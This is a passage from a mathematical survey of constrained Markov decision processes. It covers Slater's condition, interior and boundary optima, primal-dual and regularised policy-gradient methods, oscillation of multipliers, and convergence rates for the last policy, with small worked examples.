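- Slater's condition gives the feasible set itself an interior, because every policy close enough to a strictly feasible one is also feasible.

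*Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026), which concerns choosing whom to treat within a budget, imposes Slater's condition "so that the feasible set has a nonempty interior". Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, state the converse, that the condition holds when the feasible region "contains an interior point". Slater's condition and a nonempty interior are equivalent except in the trivial case where some cost equals its threshold under every policy. That constraint then excludes no policy, but no policy is strictly feasible.

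Small examples show that the three properties are distinct. The first three rows below use the earlier two-action problem, in which the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0.45 and the risky action has reward 1 and cost 0.55. The last row uses the earlier example in which two costs always add up to 1 and each of the two actions incurs one of them.

| Problem | Interior optimum | Full-support optimum | Slater's condition |
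|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, b = 0.50 | no | yes | yes |
| Two actions, b = 0.60 | yes | no | yes |
| Two actions, b = 0.45 | no | no | no |
| Two costs that add up to 1 | no | yes | no |

An interior optimal policy is strictly feasible, so Slater's condition holds and the Slater margin ξ is at least m. The converse fails in the first row, where ξ is 0.05 but the optimal policy's cost equals the threshold.

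### Why an interior optimum is also optimal without the constraint

Suppose that π* is an interior optimum of a problem with one constraint, and let π′ be any other policy, feasible or not. Consider the mixture that follows π′ with probability t and π* otherwise. Its occupancy measure is the weighted average of theirs, so

V_c(mixture) = V_c(π*) + t(V_c(π′) − V_c(π*)),

V_r(mixture) = V_r(π*) + t(V_r(π′) − V_r(π*)).

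At t = 0 the cost is m below the threshold, so the mixture is feasible for small t. If π′ costs more than π*, the mixture is feasible for any t up to m/(V_c(π′) − V_c(π*)), and otherwise it is feasible for every t. If π′ had a higher reward than π*, a feasible mixture with t > 0 would too, which contradicts the optimality of π*. Hence no policy, feasible or not, has a higher reward than π*, so π* also solves the unconstrained problem. Complementary slackness then gives λ* = 0 as the only optimal multiplier.

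The contrapositive is that if every policy that maximises the reward without the constraint has cost above b, then every constrained optimum has cost exactly b. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this for finite discounted CMDPs in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using the same mixing argument. With several constraints, the argument shows only that at least one holds with equality.

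The proof depends on mixtures. If we allow only deterministic policies in the two-action example with b = 0.5, the best feasible policy is the safe action, which has slack 0.05, although the risky action earns more. A neural network may also be unable to represent the policies used in the proof. Fan and colleagues therefore extend the result to a restricted class of policies only if the class contains a policy with the best constrained reward. Even then, the result covers only global optima, and training can stop at a local optimum with unused slack.

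### A method that aims for the boundary

Fan and colleagues build an algorithm on this fact. They argue that many methods for safe reinforcement learning check only whether a policy is feasible, so they do not determine how much of the allowed cost it should use. Their boundary-seeking policy gradient (BSPG) tracks the signed excess e = V_c(π) − b, which is negative when the policy has slack. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of V_r and V_c with respect to the policy's parameters. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, each update moves the parameters in the direction

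[g_r − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩/‖g_c‖²) g_c] − ηe g_c/‖g_c‖,

where ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is the inner product of the gradients and η > 0 is a weight. The bracket removes from the reward gradient the part that would change the cost, so a small step along it raises the reward and leaves the cost almost unchanged. The last term lowers the cost if it is above b and raises it if it is below b. Collecting the terms in g_c turns the direction into g_r − λ_t g_c, with

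λ_t = ⟨g_r, g_c⟩/‖g_c‖² + ηe/‖g_c‖.

Each step is therefore a gradient step on a Lagrangian whose multiplier λ is computed from the current gradients and excess rather than learned separately.

If the probability p of the risky action is the only parameter in the two-action example, then g_r = 1 and g_c = 0.1, so the ratio in λ_t is 10, which equals λ* at b = 0.5. At p = 0.3 the cost is 0.48, which leaves a slack of 0.02. Using half of this slack raises the reward by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Fan and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation that is accurate for small slack when the two gradients have a positive inner product.

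They also prove that the cost converges to b from either side. The theorem assumes exact gradients that change smoothly, a cost gradient that stays away from zero, and suitably decreasing step sizes. With a constant step size proportional to 1/√T, the squared excess averaged over T steps is of order 1/√T. If the parameters also converge, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising reward at cost b, but it may not be the best policy with that cost. The theorems do not cover the practical version, which estimates the excess with a neural network and normalises the gradients.

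The experiments compare BSPG with two baselines, CRPO and ESPO, on one simulated navigation task, SafetyPointGoal1-v0. CRPO improves the reward while the constraint holds and reduces the cost when it does not. ESPO combines the reward and cost gradients according to how they interact. BSPG reached the highest reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the baselines' costs settled well below it. Fan and colleagues caution that this result does not establish a general ranking. They did not compare BSPG with a method that learns a multiplier, although such methods also aim for the boundary when the constraint matters.

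BSPG moves towards the boundary even when the optimum is in the interior. Suppose we add a wasteful action with reward 0 and cost 1 to the example, and set b = 0.6. The best policy always takes the risky action, which gives reward 1 and cost 0.55. A policy with cost exactly 0.6 earns at most 8/9, because it has to take the wasteful action with probability at least 1/9. A standard multiplier update would lower λ to zero and stop there, leaving the best policy unchanged. Fan and colleagues consider this a disadvantage because the multiplier then no longer pulls the policy towards the boundary, but that matters only if the optimum lies on the boundary.

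### What slack buys, and its price

If the optimal policy π* is interior with slack m, a learned policy satisfies the constraint, with cost at most b, as long as its cost exceeds that of π* by at most m. If π* lies on the boundary, any excess cost violates the constraint. A common precaution is to tighten the constraint by solving the problem with threshold b − κ, so that errors smaller than κ cannot violate the original constraint. When the optimum is on the boundary, this loses at least λ*κ of reward, because the best reward is a concave function of the threshold. With an interior optimum, tightening by κ ≤ m loses no reward, since π* still satisfies the stricter constraint, but it is unnecessary if the learned policy's cost is within m of the optimum's.

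The table shows how the example with the safe, risky and wasteful actions changes as b increases. The last column gives the largest probability with which a feasible policy can choose the wasteful action. A policy reaches this probability by choosing the safe action the rest of the time.

| b | Best policy | Slack m | Reward lost by tightening by 0.01 | Largest probability of the wasteful action |
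|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | half safe, half risky | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.55 | risky | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | risky | 0.05 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | risky | 0.25 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | risky | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |

Above b = 0.55, the threshold has no effect on the best policy. Anyone who knew this in advance could drop the constraint and solve an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). Assuming an interior optimum therefore removes most of the difference between a CMDP and an MDP.

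The constraint can still restrict exploration, because a learner that does not know the wasteful action's reward has to try the action to find out. At b = 0.6, if every policy the learner plays must be feasible, it can try the action in at most about 27% of episodes on average. The restriction disappears only at b = 1.

A policy with nearly the best reward need not have nearly the same cost as π*. Another policy might have the same reward as π* but cost more than b, and a learner that ignored the constraint could return it. This cannot happen if the unconstrained optimum is unique and the learner's error is small enough. Suppose that every deterministic policy with a different occupancy measure earns at least g less than π*, and that no policy costs more than V_c(π*) + C. Every policy has the same occupancy measure as some mixture of deterministic policies. If the policy's reward is within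 ε of the best, the mixture puts weight at most ε/g on policies other than π*, so the policy's cost exceeds V_c(π*) by at most Cε/g. The policy is therefore feasible whenever ε ≤ gm/C. In the table's third row, g = 1, m = 0.05 and C = 0.45, so any policy with reward within 1/9 of the best is feasible.

### Why full support usually needs a regulariser

The linear program has an optimal corner with at most |S| + I positive entries. If the process can reach every state, full support requires |S||A| positive entries. The two-action example at b = 0.5 has one state and one constraint, so its optimal corner can include both actions. With ten states and four actions, a full-support corner would require at least 30 constraints.

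An optimal policy π* maximises the Lagrangian L(π, λ*), which is linear in the occupancy measure. Its occupancy measure can therefore lie away from the corners of the occupancy polytope only if other policies attain the same maximum. A linear function that reaches its maximum in the interior of a polytope is constant, so if π* has full support, every policy has the same Lagrangian value at λ*. If π* also has slack in every constraint, then λ* = 0 and every policy earns the same reward.

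Entropy regularisation changes this by adding a bonus for randomness. The objective becomes

V_r(π) + τ E[Σ_{t≥0} −γ^t log π(a_t | s_t)],

where τ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. In the two-action example it is

p + τ(−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)).

The slope of the entropy term is τ log((1 − p)/p). It grows without limit as p approaches 0 and falls without limit as p approaches 1, so the best p is always strictly between 0 and 1. Without a constraint, the best p is 1/(1 + e^(−1/τ)), or about 0.88 for τ = 0.5.

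The bonus can also create slack in cost. At b = 0.54, the original optimum is p = 0.9, with cost exactly 0.54. With τ = 0.5, the regularised optimum stays at p = 0.88, with cost 0.538 and about 0.02 less reward. Log barriers similarly add a term that tends to −∞ as the slack in the cost constraint shrinks to zero.

Ying and colleagues prove that the regularised Lagrangian has exactly one maximising policy for each λ. Without entropy, the best response in the two-action example jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as λ passes 10. With τ = 0.1, it moves only from about 0.525 at λ = 9.9 to 0.475 at λ = 10.1. Because the maximising policy is unique, the dual function has no kinks, although its slope can change faster as τ gets smaller. The proof also requires every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency. They note that this holds when every state has a positive chance of being the starting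 state.

In *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) study an agent that faces a sequence of CMDPs and learns a good starting policy for new ones. They place the requirement on this starting policy instead: "we need the initial policy to have full support". Formally, they require every action to have probability at least ϱ > 0 in every state.

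This assumption keeps a term in the analysis of CRPO finite. After M steps, the bounds on reward shortfall and constraint violation include

(2/(αM)) E[KL(π*(· | s), π₀(· | s))],

where α is the step size, π₀ is the initial policy and the average is over the states that π* visits. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_a π*(a | s) log(π*(a | s)/π₀(a | s)). It is infinite if π₀ never takes an action that π* uses. With the minimum probability ϱ, it is at most log(1/ϱ), or about 4.6 for ϱ = 0.01. The optimal policy itself can still be deterministic.

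### Unique and non-degenerate optima

Other proofs assume a form of uniqueness of the optimum. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, assume that all optimal policies visit the states with the same discounted frequencies. One of their algorithms then approaches the set of optimal policies at a geometric rate, provided that Slater's condition holds and every state has a positive starting probability. The proof measures the distance to this set with each state weighted by how often an optimal policy visits it. The assumption is weaker than having only one optimal policy. For example, it always holds in a problem with one state, however many policies are optimal.

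Non-degeneracy is a property of the corner where the optimum lies. A basis specifies a corner by listing which state-action pairs may have positive entries and which cost constraints hold with equality, and linear equations then determine the entries. A corner is degenerate if more than one basis describes it. This happens in the two-action example at b = 0.55, where two bases give p = 1. One allows only the risky action and does not require the cost constraint to hold with equality, while the other allows both actions and does require it. Slight errors in the estimated costs can make an algorithm switch from one basis to the other.

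Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, show how settling on one basis helps a learner. They want a bound on the number of samples that is smaller for easier problems. For ordinary decision processes, such bounds often depend on the gap in reward between the optimal policy and the next best. In a CMDP, this gap is zero because randomised policies can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. Comparing only the corners of the feasible polytope restores a positive gap.

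Their learner uses a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled reward, costs and next state for any state-action pair. It estimates the linear program, then tries deleting state-action pairs one at a time, keeping each deletion that changes the estimated value by no more than estimation error could explain. It then tests the cost constraints in the same way. Because the learner follows a fixed order, it ends at the same basis each time, even if several are optimal. This holds with high probability once the error is small compared with the smallest positive change in value that such deletions can cause. Earlier work on online linear programming often assumed a unique, non-degenerate solution, but this procedure does not need that assumption.

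Solving the basis equations once with estimated coefficients would leave an error of order 1/√N after N samples of each pair. Jiang and Ye reduce the average error to order log N/N by solving the equations again in every round, with the thresholds adjusted for what earlier rounds used. In the two-action example with b = 0.5 and N = 100, the total budget is 50. If the first 50 rounds use 26 instead of 25, the remaining rounds have 24, or 0.48 each, and the solution moves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.3.

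The resulting policy has expected reward shortfall and constraint violation of at most ε each after a number of samples of order

log²(1/ε)/ε,

compared with 1/ε² in the worst-case bounds. For ε = 0.001, these expressions are about 48,000 and 1,000,000, before the constants.

The bound's constants can outweigh the gain. The bound can grow with the inverse square of the smallest change in value and with the inverse of the smallest positive entry of the optimal occupancy measure. At b = 0.549 in the two-action example, the best p is 0.99, and deleting the constraint raises the reward by only 0.01. The squared change then contributes a factor of up to 10,000, and the safe action's probability of 0.01 contributes another factor of 100. The bound also grows faster with the number of states, as |S|⁴ for problems without cost constraints, whereas the best worst-case bounds grow as |S|.

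Slater's condition is still needed without the non-degeneracy assumption. Jiang and Ye assume that every state has an action with no cost, so the Slater margin equals the smallest threshold. They use this margin to bound how much errors in the estimated program can change its value. *Adaptive Resolving Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximations* (2025) uses the same approach of finding one basis and repeatedly re-solving its equations, and extends it beyond tables of individual states and actions.

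## Primal-dual policy gradient: how the margin enters the proof

Primal-dual algorithms update the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier λ (the dual variable) together in small steps. The natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD) of Ding and colleagues is convenient to study because its proof uses the Slater margin ξ at only a few points. The proof covers only the average of all the policies the algorithm produces. Any single policy, including the last, can violate the constraint, and guarantees for single policies require different algorithms.

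### The two updates

NPG-PD applies to discounted problems in which each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1. Its policy update uses advantages. The reward advantage A_r(s, a) is the change in expected total reward if the agent takes action a once in state s and then returns to the current policy, compared with following that policy throughout. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. In iteration t, the algorithm multiplies each probability π_t(a | s) by

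exp[(η₁/(1 − γ)) (A_r(s, a) − λ_t A_c(s, a))],

where η₁ is a step size, and then rescales the probabilities in each state so that they add up to 1. Actions that do better than the current policy on the priced reward r − λ_t c become more likely. The multiplier update is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η₂(V_c(π_t) − b), clipped to the interval from 0 to C,

where η₂ is a second step size and C is a cap.

An ordinary gradient step changes the policy most in states it visits often and hardly at all in the others. The natural gradient corrects this by multiplying the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. For softmax policies with one parameter per state and action, the visit frequencies cancel and only the multiplication above remains. The resulting error bounds do not depend on the number of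 states or actions. Ding and colleagues also analysed a plain projected gradient version, whose error bound falls only as T^(−1/4) after T iterations, grows with |S||A|, and requires an initial policy whose reward is at least that of π*.

Their main theorem assumes that the algorithm can compute values and advantages exactly. With η₁ = 2 log|A|, η₂ = 2(1 − γ)/√T and C = 2/((1 − γ)ξ), it gives

average reward shortfall ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)²√T),

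average violation ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)²√T).

The average violation is the positive part of the average of V_c(π_t) − b, or the weak violation divided by T. The algorithm takes about 1/ε² iterations to reach accuracy ε, or about 1/ε⁴ sampled trajectories if it has to estimate the values.

### From a Lagrangian bound to a violation bound

Each policy update raises V_r − λ_t V_c or leaves it unchanged, but it can lower the reward or raise the cost. The proof therefore cannot follow either of them from one iteration to the next, and compares averages with the optimal policy π* instead. The policy updates guarantee

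(1/T) Σ_t [L(π*, λ_t) − L(π_t, λ_t)] ≤ log|A|/(η₁T) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + 2η₂/(1 − γ)³.

This holds because each Lagrangian gap on the left equals a decrease in the KL divergence from π* to π_t, divided by η₁, plus a correction kept small by the improvement from π_t to π_{t+1}. If the first policy is uniform, the divergence starts at no more than log|A|, so it can decrease by at most that much in total. The term with η₂ appears because λ changes between iterations.

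The multiplier updates satisfy a similar inequality. For every fixed λ between 0 and C, and a start at λ₀ = 0,

(1/T) Σ_t (λ − λ_t)(V_c(π_t) − b) ≤ λ²/(2η₂T) + η₂/(2(1 − γ)²).

This follows from expanding the squared distance between λ_{t+1} and λ, since clipping to an interval never moves a number further from a point inside it.

Adding the two inequalities removes the changing multipliers λ_t, because π* is feasible. What remains is

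average reward shortfall + λ × (average of V_c(π_t) − b) ≤ the sum of the two right-hand sides.

The average of the T occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy π′, whose reward and cost are the averages over the run. Let x = max(0, V_c(π′) − b) be its violation, and let B be the right-hand side at λ = C. If x is positive, setting λ = C gives

V_r(π*) − V_r(π′) + Cx ≤ B.

This does not yet limit x, because π′ may earn more than π* by violating the constraint. The shadow-price inequality from the section on the Lagrangian limits that extra reward: relaxing the threshold by x raises the best reward by at most λ*x. Therefore (C − λ*)x ≤ B, or

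x ≤ B/(C − λ*).

The two-action example shows why C has to exceed λ*. The safe action has reward 0 and cost b − 0.05, the risky action has reward 1 and cost b + 0.05, and λ* = 10. Always taking the risky action earns 0.5 more than the optimum and has x = 0.05. With C = 10, the left-hand side for this policy is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so even B = 0 would not rule the policy out. With C = 20, the left-hand side is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so any B below 0.5 rules it out.

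Raising C further also increases B, which contains the term C²/(2η₂T). After division by C − λ*, this term is smallest at C = 2λ*. The designer does not know λ*, so Ding and colleagues set C = 2/((1 − γ)ξ), twice the upper bound on λ*. Since C is then at least 2λ*, the violation is at most 2B/C.

### Every place where the margin appears

The margin enters this argument at four points:

- Slater's condition gives the bound λ* ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ξ), which makes a finite cap possible.
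- The algorithm clips λ at C = 2/((1 − γ)ξ), so ξ is one of its inputs.
- The term C²/(2η₂T) equals 2/(η₂(1 − γ)²ξ²T), so B grows as 1/ξ² when the margin is small.
- Since C − λ* is at least 1/((1 − γ)ξ), dividing by it multiplies B by at most (1 − γ)ξ. This leaves the 2/ξ in the theorem. The parts of B without ξ become the 4ξ.

The reward bound comes from setting λ = 0, for which the term λ²/(2η₂T) vanishes, so it contains no ξ.

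Suppose γ = 0.9 and both averages should be at most 0.1. The reward bound then requires 49 million iterations, whatever the margin ξ. The violation bound requires 36 million for ξ = 1, about 416 million for ξ = 0.1 and about 40 billion for ξ = 0.01. These are worst-case figures, and the earlier table of multipliers showed how pessimistic 1/ξ can be for a particular problem.

### A wrong, unknown or zero margin

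An underestimate of ξ is safe but makes C larger than necessary, and the violation bound grows in inverse proportion to the estimate.

Overestimating the margin ξ can make the algorithm violate the constraint however long it runs. In the two-action example there is a single decision and no discounting, so the cap on λ is 2/ξ = 40. An estimate of ξ = 0.25 lowers the cap to 8, which is below λ* = 10. The risky action is then the better choice at every permitted λ. The policy approaches p = 1, where p is the probability of the risky action, λ stays at 8, and every further episode has an expected cost 0.05 above the threshold. Any estimate below 0.2 would have kept the cap above 10. In problems where λ* is close to 1/ξ, overestimating the margin by a factor of two is enough to lose the guarantee.

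If ξ is unknown, the exact version of NPG-PD can run without the cap on λ_t. Its step sizes don't contain ξ, and the proof never uses λ_t ≤ C, so C is needed only as a comparison value in the analysis. But without ξ, the designer can't tell how many iterations are enough. Algorithms that estimate values from samples depend more on the cap, because the penalized reward r − λc has a range of 1 + C and the estimation error grows with that range.

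The exact argument still holds when ξ = 0, because a finite feasible problem has a finite optimal multiplier and the violation bound requires only C > λ*. In the earlier variant of the example, where the safe action costs exactly b, the smallest optimal multiplier is 20, so comparing with C = 40 gives x ≤ B/20. The formula for C no longer works, however, because 2/ξ is infinite. If the costs are estimated, the estimated CMDP may also be infeasible, in which case λ rises to the designer's cap. Algorithms that need no margin control the violation in other ways.

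### Oscillation and cancellation

Exact dual descent, a simpler relative of NPG-PD, fully maximises L(π, λ_t) at each step instead of updating the policy gradually. In the two-action example, it chooses p = 1 when λ is below 10 and p = 0 when λ is above 10. If λ starts at 9.99 and the step size is 1, the risky action exceeds the threshold by 0.05, so λ rises to 10.04. The safe action then has a slack of 0.05, so λ returns to 9.99, and the two policies alternate forever.

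As with the varying multiplier of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the average is optimal and the weak violation is zero after any even number of episodes, but the strong violation grows by an average of 0.025 per episode.

The algorithm does not correct this because of how it updates the multiplier. If no clipping occurs, the change in λ over a run equals the step size times the total signed excess. A bounded λ therefore keeps the weak violation bounded, but λ returns to the same value whether every policy has cost b or an unsafe policy alternates with a safe one. A smaller step size does not remove the alternation. If λ starts at 0 and the step size is 1, the algorithm plays the risky action for about 200 episodes before λ reaches 10. With a step size of 0.1, this takes about 2,000 episodes, and the policy then jumps between the same two extremes.

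Gradual policy updates turn the jumps into a cycle. While λ is below 10, p rises. Once p exceeds 0.5, λ rises too, but p keeps rising until λ passes 10, and by then p is well above 0.5. For very small steps, the pair (p, λ) circles the solution (0.5, 10) without getting closer. Lu, Lin and colleagues plotted such oscillations for NPG-PD on a problem with one state and two actions (*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, 2026).

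So the average can converge while the last policy remains unsafe. Deploying the average as a mixture requires storing every policy from the run, and in the example half the draws produce the risky action. The proof's π′ is a single stationary policy with the same average reward and cost, but computing it requires the occupancy measures of all the policies, which a learner without a model doesn't have. Tightening the threshold doesn't make the last policy safe. With b − 0.01 in place of b, dual descent plays the risky action in 40% of episodes instead of 50%, and each of those episodes still has cost b + 0.05.

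The oscillation also appears in larger problems. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the reward and constraint negatively correlated, because otherwise a policy can often satisfy the constraint without losing reward, and then no oscillation occurs. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. A larger learning rate made it oscillate faster but didn't change the size of the swings.

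### Damping the cycle

Regularisation adds τ(H(π) + λ²/2) to the Lagrangian, where τH(π) is the entropy bonus from the section on interior optima. The policy update then works with the reward r − λc − τ log π, and the multiplier update becomes

λ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)λ_t + η(V_c(π_t) − b), again with clipping.

The entropy term moves the policy towards equal action probabilities, and the factor 1 − ητ shrinks λ towards zero. With a small enough step size η, these two effects make the iterates spiral inward instead of cycling.

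The point where the spiral ends is not quite the solution of the original problem. When λ stops changing, V_c(π) − b = τλ, so the policy at rest violates the constraint slightly whenever λ is positive. In the two-action example:

| τ | p at rest | λ at rest | Cost above b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.51 | 10 | 0.001 |

At τ = 0.01, the pull on the multiplier is so strong that λ never reaches 10, and the policy almost always takes the risky action. A small violation requires a small τ, but regularised methods then converge slowly, because each update multiplies the distance to the resting point by about 1 − ητ.

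In their 2023 paper on last iterates, Ding and colleagues proved such a result for one constraint and exact values. They measure the distance Φ_t to the resting point by a KL divergence for the policy and a squared difference for the multiplier, and show that

Φ_{t+1} ≤ e^(−ητt) Φ₁ + (η/τ) × constant.

For small margins the constant grows as 1/ξ², because the multiplier can be as large as 1/((1 − γ)ξ) and the policy's gradients grow with it. The step size must therefore shrink in proportion to ξ² to keep the remaining error fixed, which requires correspondingly more iterations. The multiplier's cap here has no factor of two because the proof tracks the distance to the resting point and does not need C − λ* to be large. The algorithm also gives every action a small minimum probability to keep the gradients bounded.

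With several constraints, the argument that divides by C − λ* does not carry over to a regularised problem. Müller and colleagues solve this by making the cap much larger. For episodes of H steps, they bound the violation of each constraint by

H^(3/2) √(2Φ_t) + τC + (H²/ξ + τH log|A|)/C.

For a violation of order ε, C must be of order H²/(ξε) so that the last term is small. Keeping τC of order ε then requires τ to be as small as order ξε²/H². A small margin ξ therefore slows this method because it requires both a larger cap C and weaker damping τ.

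An online version of the method, by the same authors, handles unknown CMDPs by adding exploration bonuses to its estimates of the rewards and of the constraint. Its strong regret, which adds only the positive shortfalls in reward, and its strong violation both grow at most as K^0.93 over K episodes. This was the first sublinear bound on strong regret and strong violation for a primal-dual algorithm, but it is weak in practice. The bound on the violation per episode falls roughly as K^(−1/14), so reducing it tenfold takes about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. The simulations used parameters set by hand, because those from the theorem showed a benefit only after very many episodes. With the hand-set parameters, the strong violation grew much more slowly than the bound. The paper says that the algorithm requires no prior knowledge of the CMDP, but the theorem sets the step size proportional to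 the margin ξ and the cap proportional to 1/ξ, so the designer needs to know ξ or at least a lower bound on it.

### Quadratic penalties and optimistic steps

A quadratic penalty can remove the jump between extreme policies without moving the solution. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the augmented Lagrangian method, which chooses π_k to maximise

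V_r(π) − (1/(2η)) max(0, λ_k + η(V_c(π) − b))²

and then sets λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(V_c(π_k) − b)). In the two-action example at λ = 10, the only maximiser is p = 0.5, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian is the same for every p. With η = 1,000 and a start at λ = 0, the first policy has p = 0.6 and exceeds the threshold by 0.01. This raises λ to 10, and every later policy has p = 0.5.

For an unknown CMDP, the method achieves strong regret and strong violation of order √K, up to logarithmic factors. It assumes more than Slater's condition, because the learner must know a strictly feasible policy and a lower bound on that policy's slack. The learner first plays this policy repeatedly, until the policy also has slack in every estimated CMDP that the algorithm will use. For a small slack s, this phase takes on the order of 1/s² episodes. The maximisation is also harder than solving an ordinary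 Markov decision process, because the squared term is not a sum of rewards over steps. Müller and colleagues reduce it to a series of ordinary problems, so each episode takes more computation than a primal-dual update.

Optimistic gradient methods keep the ordinary Lagrangian but change the order of the calculations. From a base policy and multiplier, each iteration takes a trial step with the most recent gradients, computes new gradients at the trial point, and uses them to update the base pair. When the ordinary method cycles, each policy update uses a multiplier that is about to change. The gradient at the trial point accounts for part of that change, which turns the step toward the center of the cycle.

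Ding and colleagues proved the geometric rate mentioned earlier for this method, assuming that all optimal policies visit the states equally often. Each iteration multiplies the squared distance to the set of solutions by 1/(1 + q). When ξ is small, q is proportional to ξ² for a given step size, so the number of iterations needed grows as 1/ξ². The rate also contains a positive constant that depends on the problem and has no explicit formula. Lu and colleagues object that such constants may be unbounded, in which case a geometric rate gives little information about the number of iterations.

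A comparison on one test problem supports the theory. The optimistic method barely oscillated and reached the highest reward. The regularised method oscillated at first and settled at a slightly lower reward. The final policies of both methods satisfied the constraint, but the final policy of NPG-PD did not.

### A multiplier with only two values

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, obtain √K bounds on strong regret and strong violation without regularisation. Their multiplier does not accumulate past excesses. For an episode of H steps and one constraint, it is

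λ_k = (H + 1)/ξ if the estimated cost of π_k exceeds b, and λ_k = 0 otherwise.

The cost estimate is optimistic, so the penalty applies only if the policy looks infeasible even after allowing for uncertainty. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier of this form.

Leaving estimation errors aside, a short calculation shows why cancellation cannot occur. Suppose that π_k exceeds the threshold by x > 0. By the bound λ* ≤ H/ξ, it earns at most Hx/ξ more than π*, while its penalty is (H + 1)x/ξ. Hence

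L(π*, λ_k) − L(π_k, λ_k) ≥ x/ξ.

If π_k is feasible, then λ_k = 0, and the difference is at least V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k), which is nonnegative. The differences therefore cannot cancel across episodes. The policy algorithm keeps their sum below a bound of order √K/ξ, where the 1/ξ comes from the range of the penalised rewards. The strong regret has the same bound. For the strong violation, multiplying by ξ cancels the 1/ξ and leaves a bound of order √K.

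The dependence on the margin is the reverse of NPG-PD's, where the violation bound contains 1/ξ and the reward bound does not. The algorithm still needs ξ, or a lower bound on it, as an input. If a lower bound is used, the regret bound grows in inverse proportion to that lower bound.

In the two-action example, the penalty is 2/0.05 = 40. For p up to 0.5, the penalised reward is p. Above 0.5 it is p − 4(p − 0.5), which falls as p grows. An algorithm that changes p in small steps therefore hovers around 0.5. An algorithm that fully maximised the current Lagrangian would jump to p = 1 whenever the multiplier was zero and to p = 0 whenever it was 40, so the policy update has to be gradual. Stradi and colleagues take their update from an existing algorithm designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes.

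An earlier algorithm by Efroni and co-authors (2020) already had strong bounds of order √K, but it solves a linear program in every episode. The policy algorithm of Stradi and colleagues works state by state, which takes much less computation.

A bound on the strong violation does not guarantee a good final policy. If the strong violation grows as √K, about √K episodes can exceed the threshold by a fixed amount, and the last episode may be one of them. The proof for the regularised online algorithm of Müller and colleagues also covers the last policy, though with a much slower rate.

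### Faster rates for the last policy

Two papers from autumn 2026 improve the rates for regularised methods. The table gives the order of the number of policy updates or episodes needed for the last policy to have reward within ε of the optimum and violate no constraint by more than ε.

| Method | Order | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | exact values, one constraint |
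| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/ε) | exact values, equal visits under all optimal policies |
| Müller and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε¹⁰ | exact values, finite horizon |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per multiplier update | 1/ε^3.5 | exact values, discounted |
| Lu and colleagues, many policy updates per multiplier update | 1/ε² | exact values, discounted |
| Müller and colleagues, online | 1/ε¹⁴ | sampled episodes |
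| Tran and colleagues, online | 1/ε⁶ | sampled episodes |

Lu and colleagues start from dual descent on the entropy-regularised problem. Its dual function is differentiable, so the algorithm can find the best multiplier by gradient descent. It then solves the regularised problem once more at that multiplier, which yields one stochastic policy to deploy. However, every multiplier update requires solving a decision process almost exactly.

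If the algorithm makes only k policy updates before each multiplier update, the order is 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^k). The exponent is 3.5 for k = 1, 2.75 for k = 2 and about 2.19 for k = 4, so a few policy updates per multiplier update achieve most of the possible gain. The result requires a good initial policy, which the algorithm obtains by solving the first regularised problem accurately.

Their analysis also drops the coverage assumption that the process has a positive probability of starting in every state. Most earlier results in their comparison rely on this assumption. They list the regularised method of Ding and colleagues among these, although the 2023 paper presents not needing such an assumption as one of the method's advantages. The comparison ranks methods only by the power of ε, so a smaller exponent does not show that a method also performs better when the margin is small.

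For learning from sampled episodes, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) sharpened the earlier regularised analysis and extended it to large state spaces. Its algorithm estimates values without a model of the transitions and represents the policy by a fixed number of parameters. In linear CMDPs, where the transitions, rewards and costs are linear in known features of each state and action, the number of episodes needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. The proof separates the inward pull of the regularised updates from the errors in value estimates and in the fitted policy, so the same argument covers several ways of collecting data.

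In low-rank models, the learner also has to discover the features. For these models, Zhou and colleagues prove a √K bound for their first algorithm, but it concerns weak violation and so does not exclude the oscillation described above. Tran and colleagues cover the last policy, but they assume Slater's condition and set the cap on each multiplier to at least H/ξ, so the learner needs a positive lower bound on the margin before the first episode.

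## Zero violation from samples: its price, and why it needs a margin

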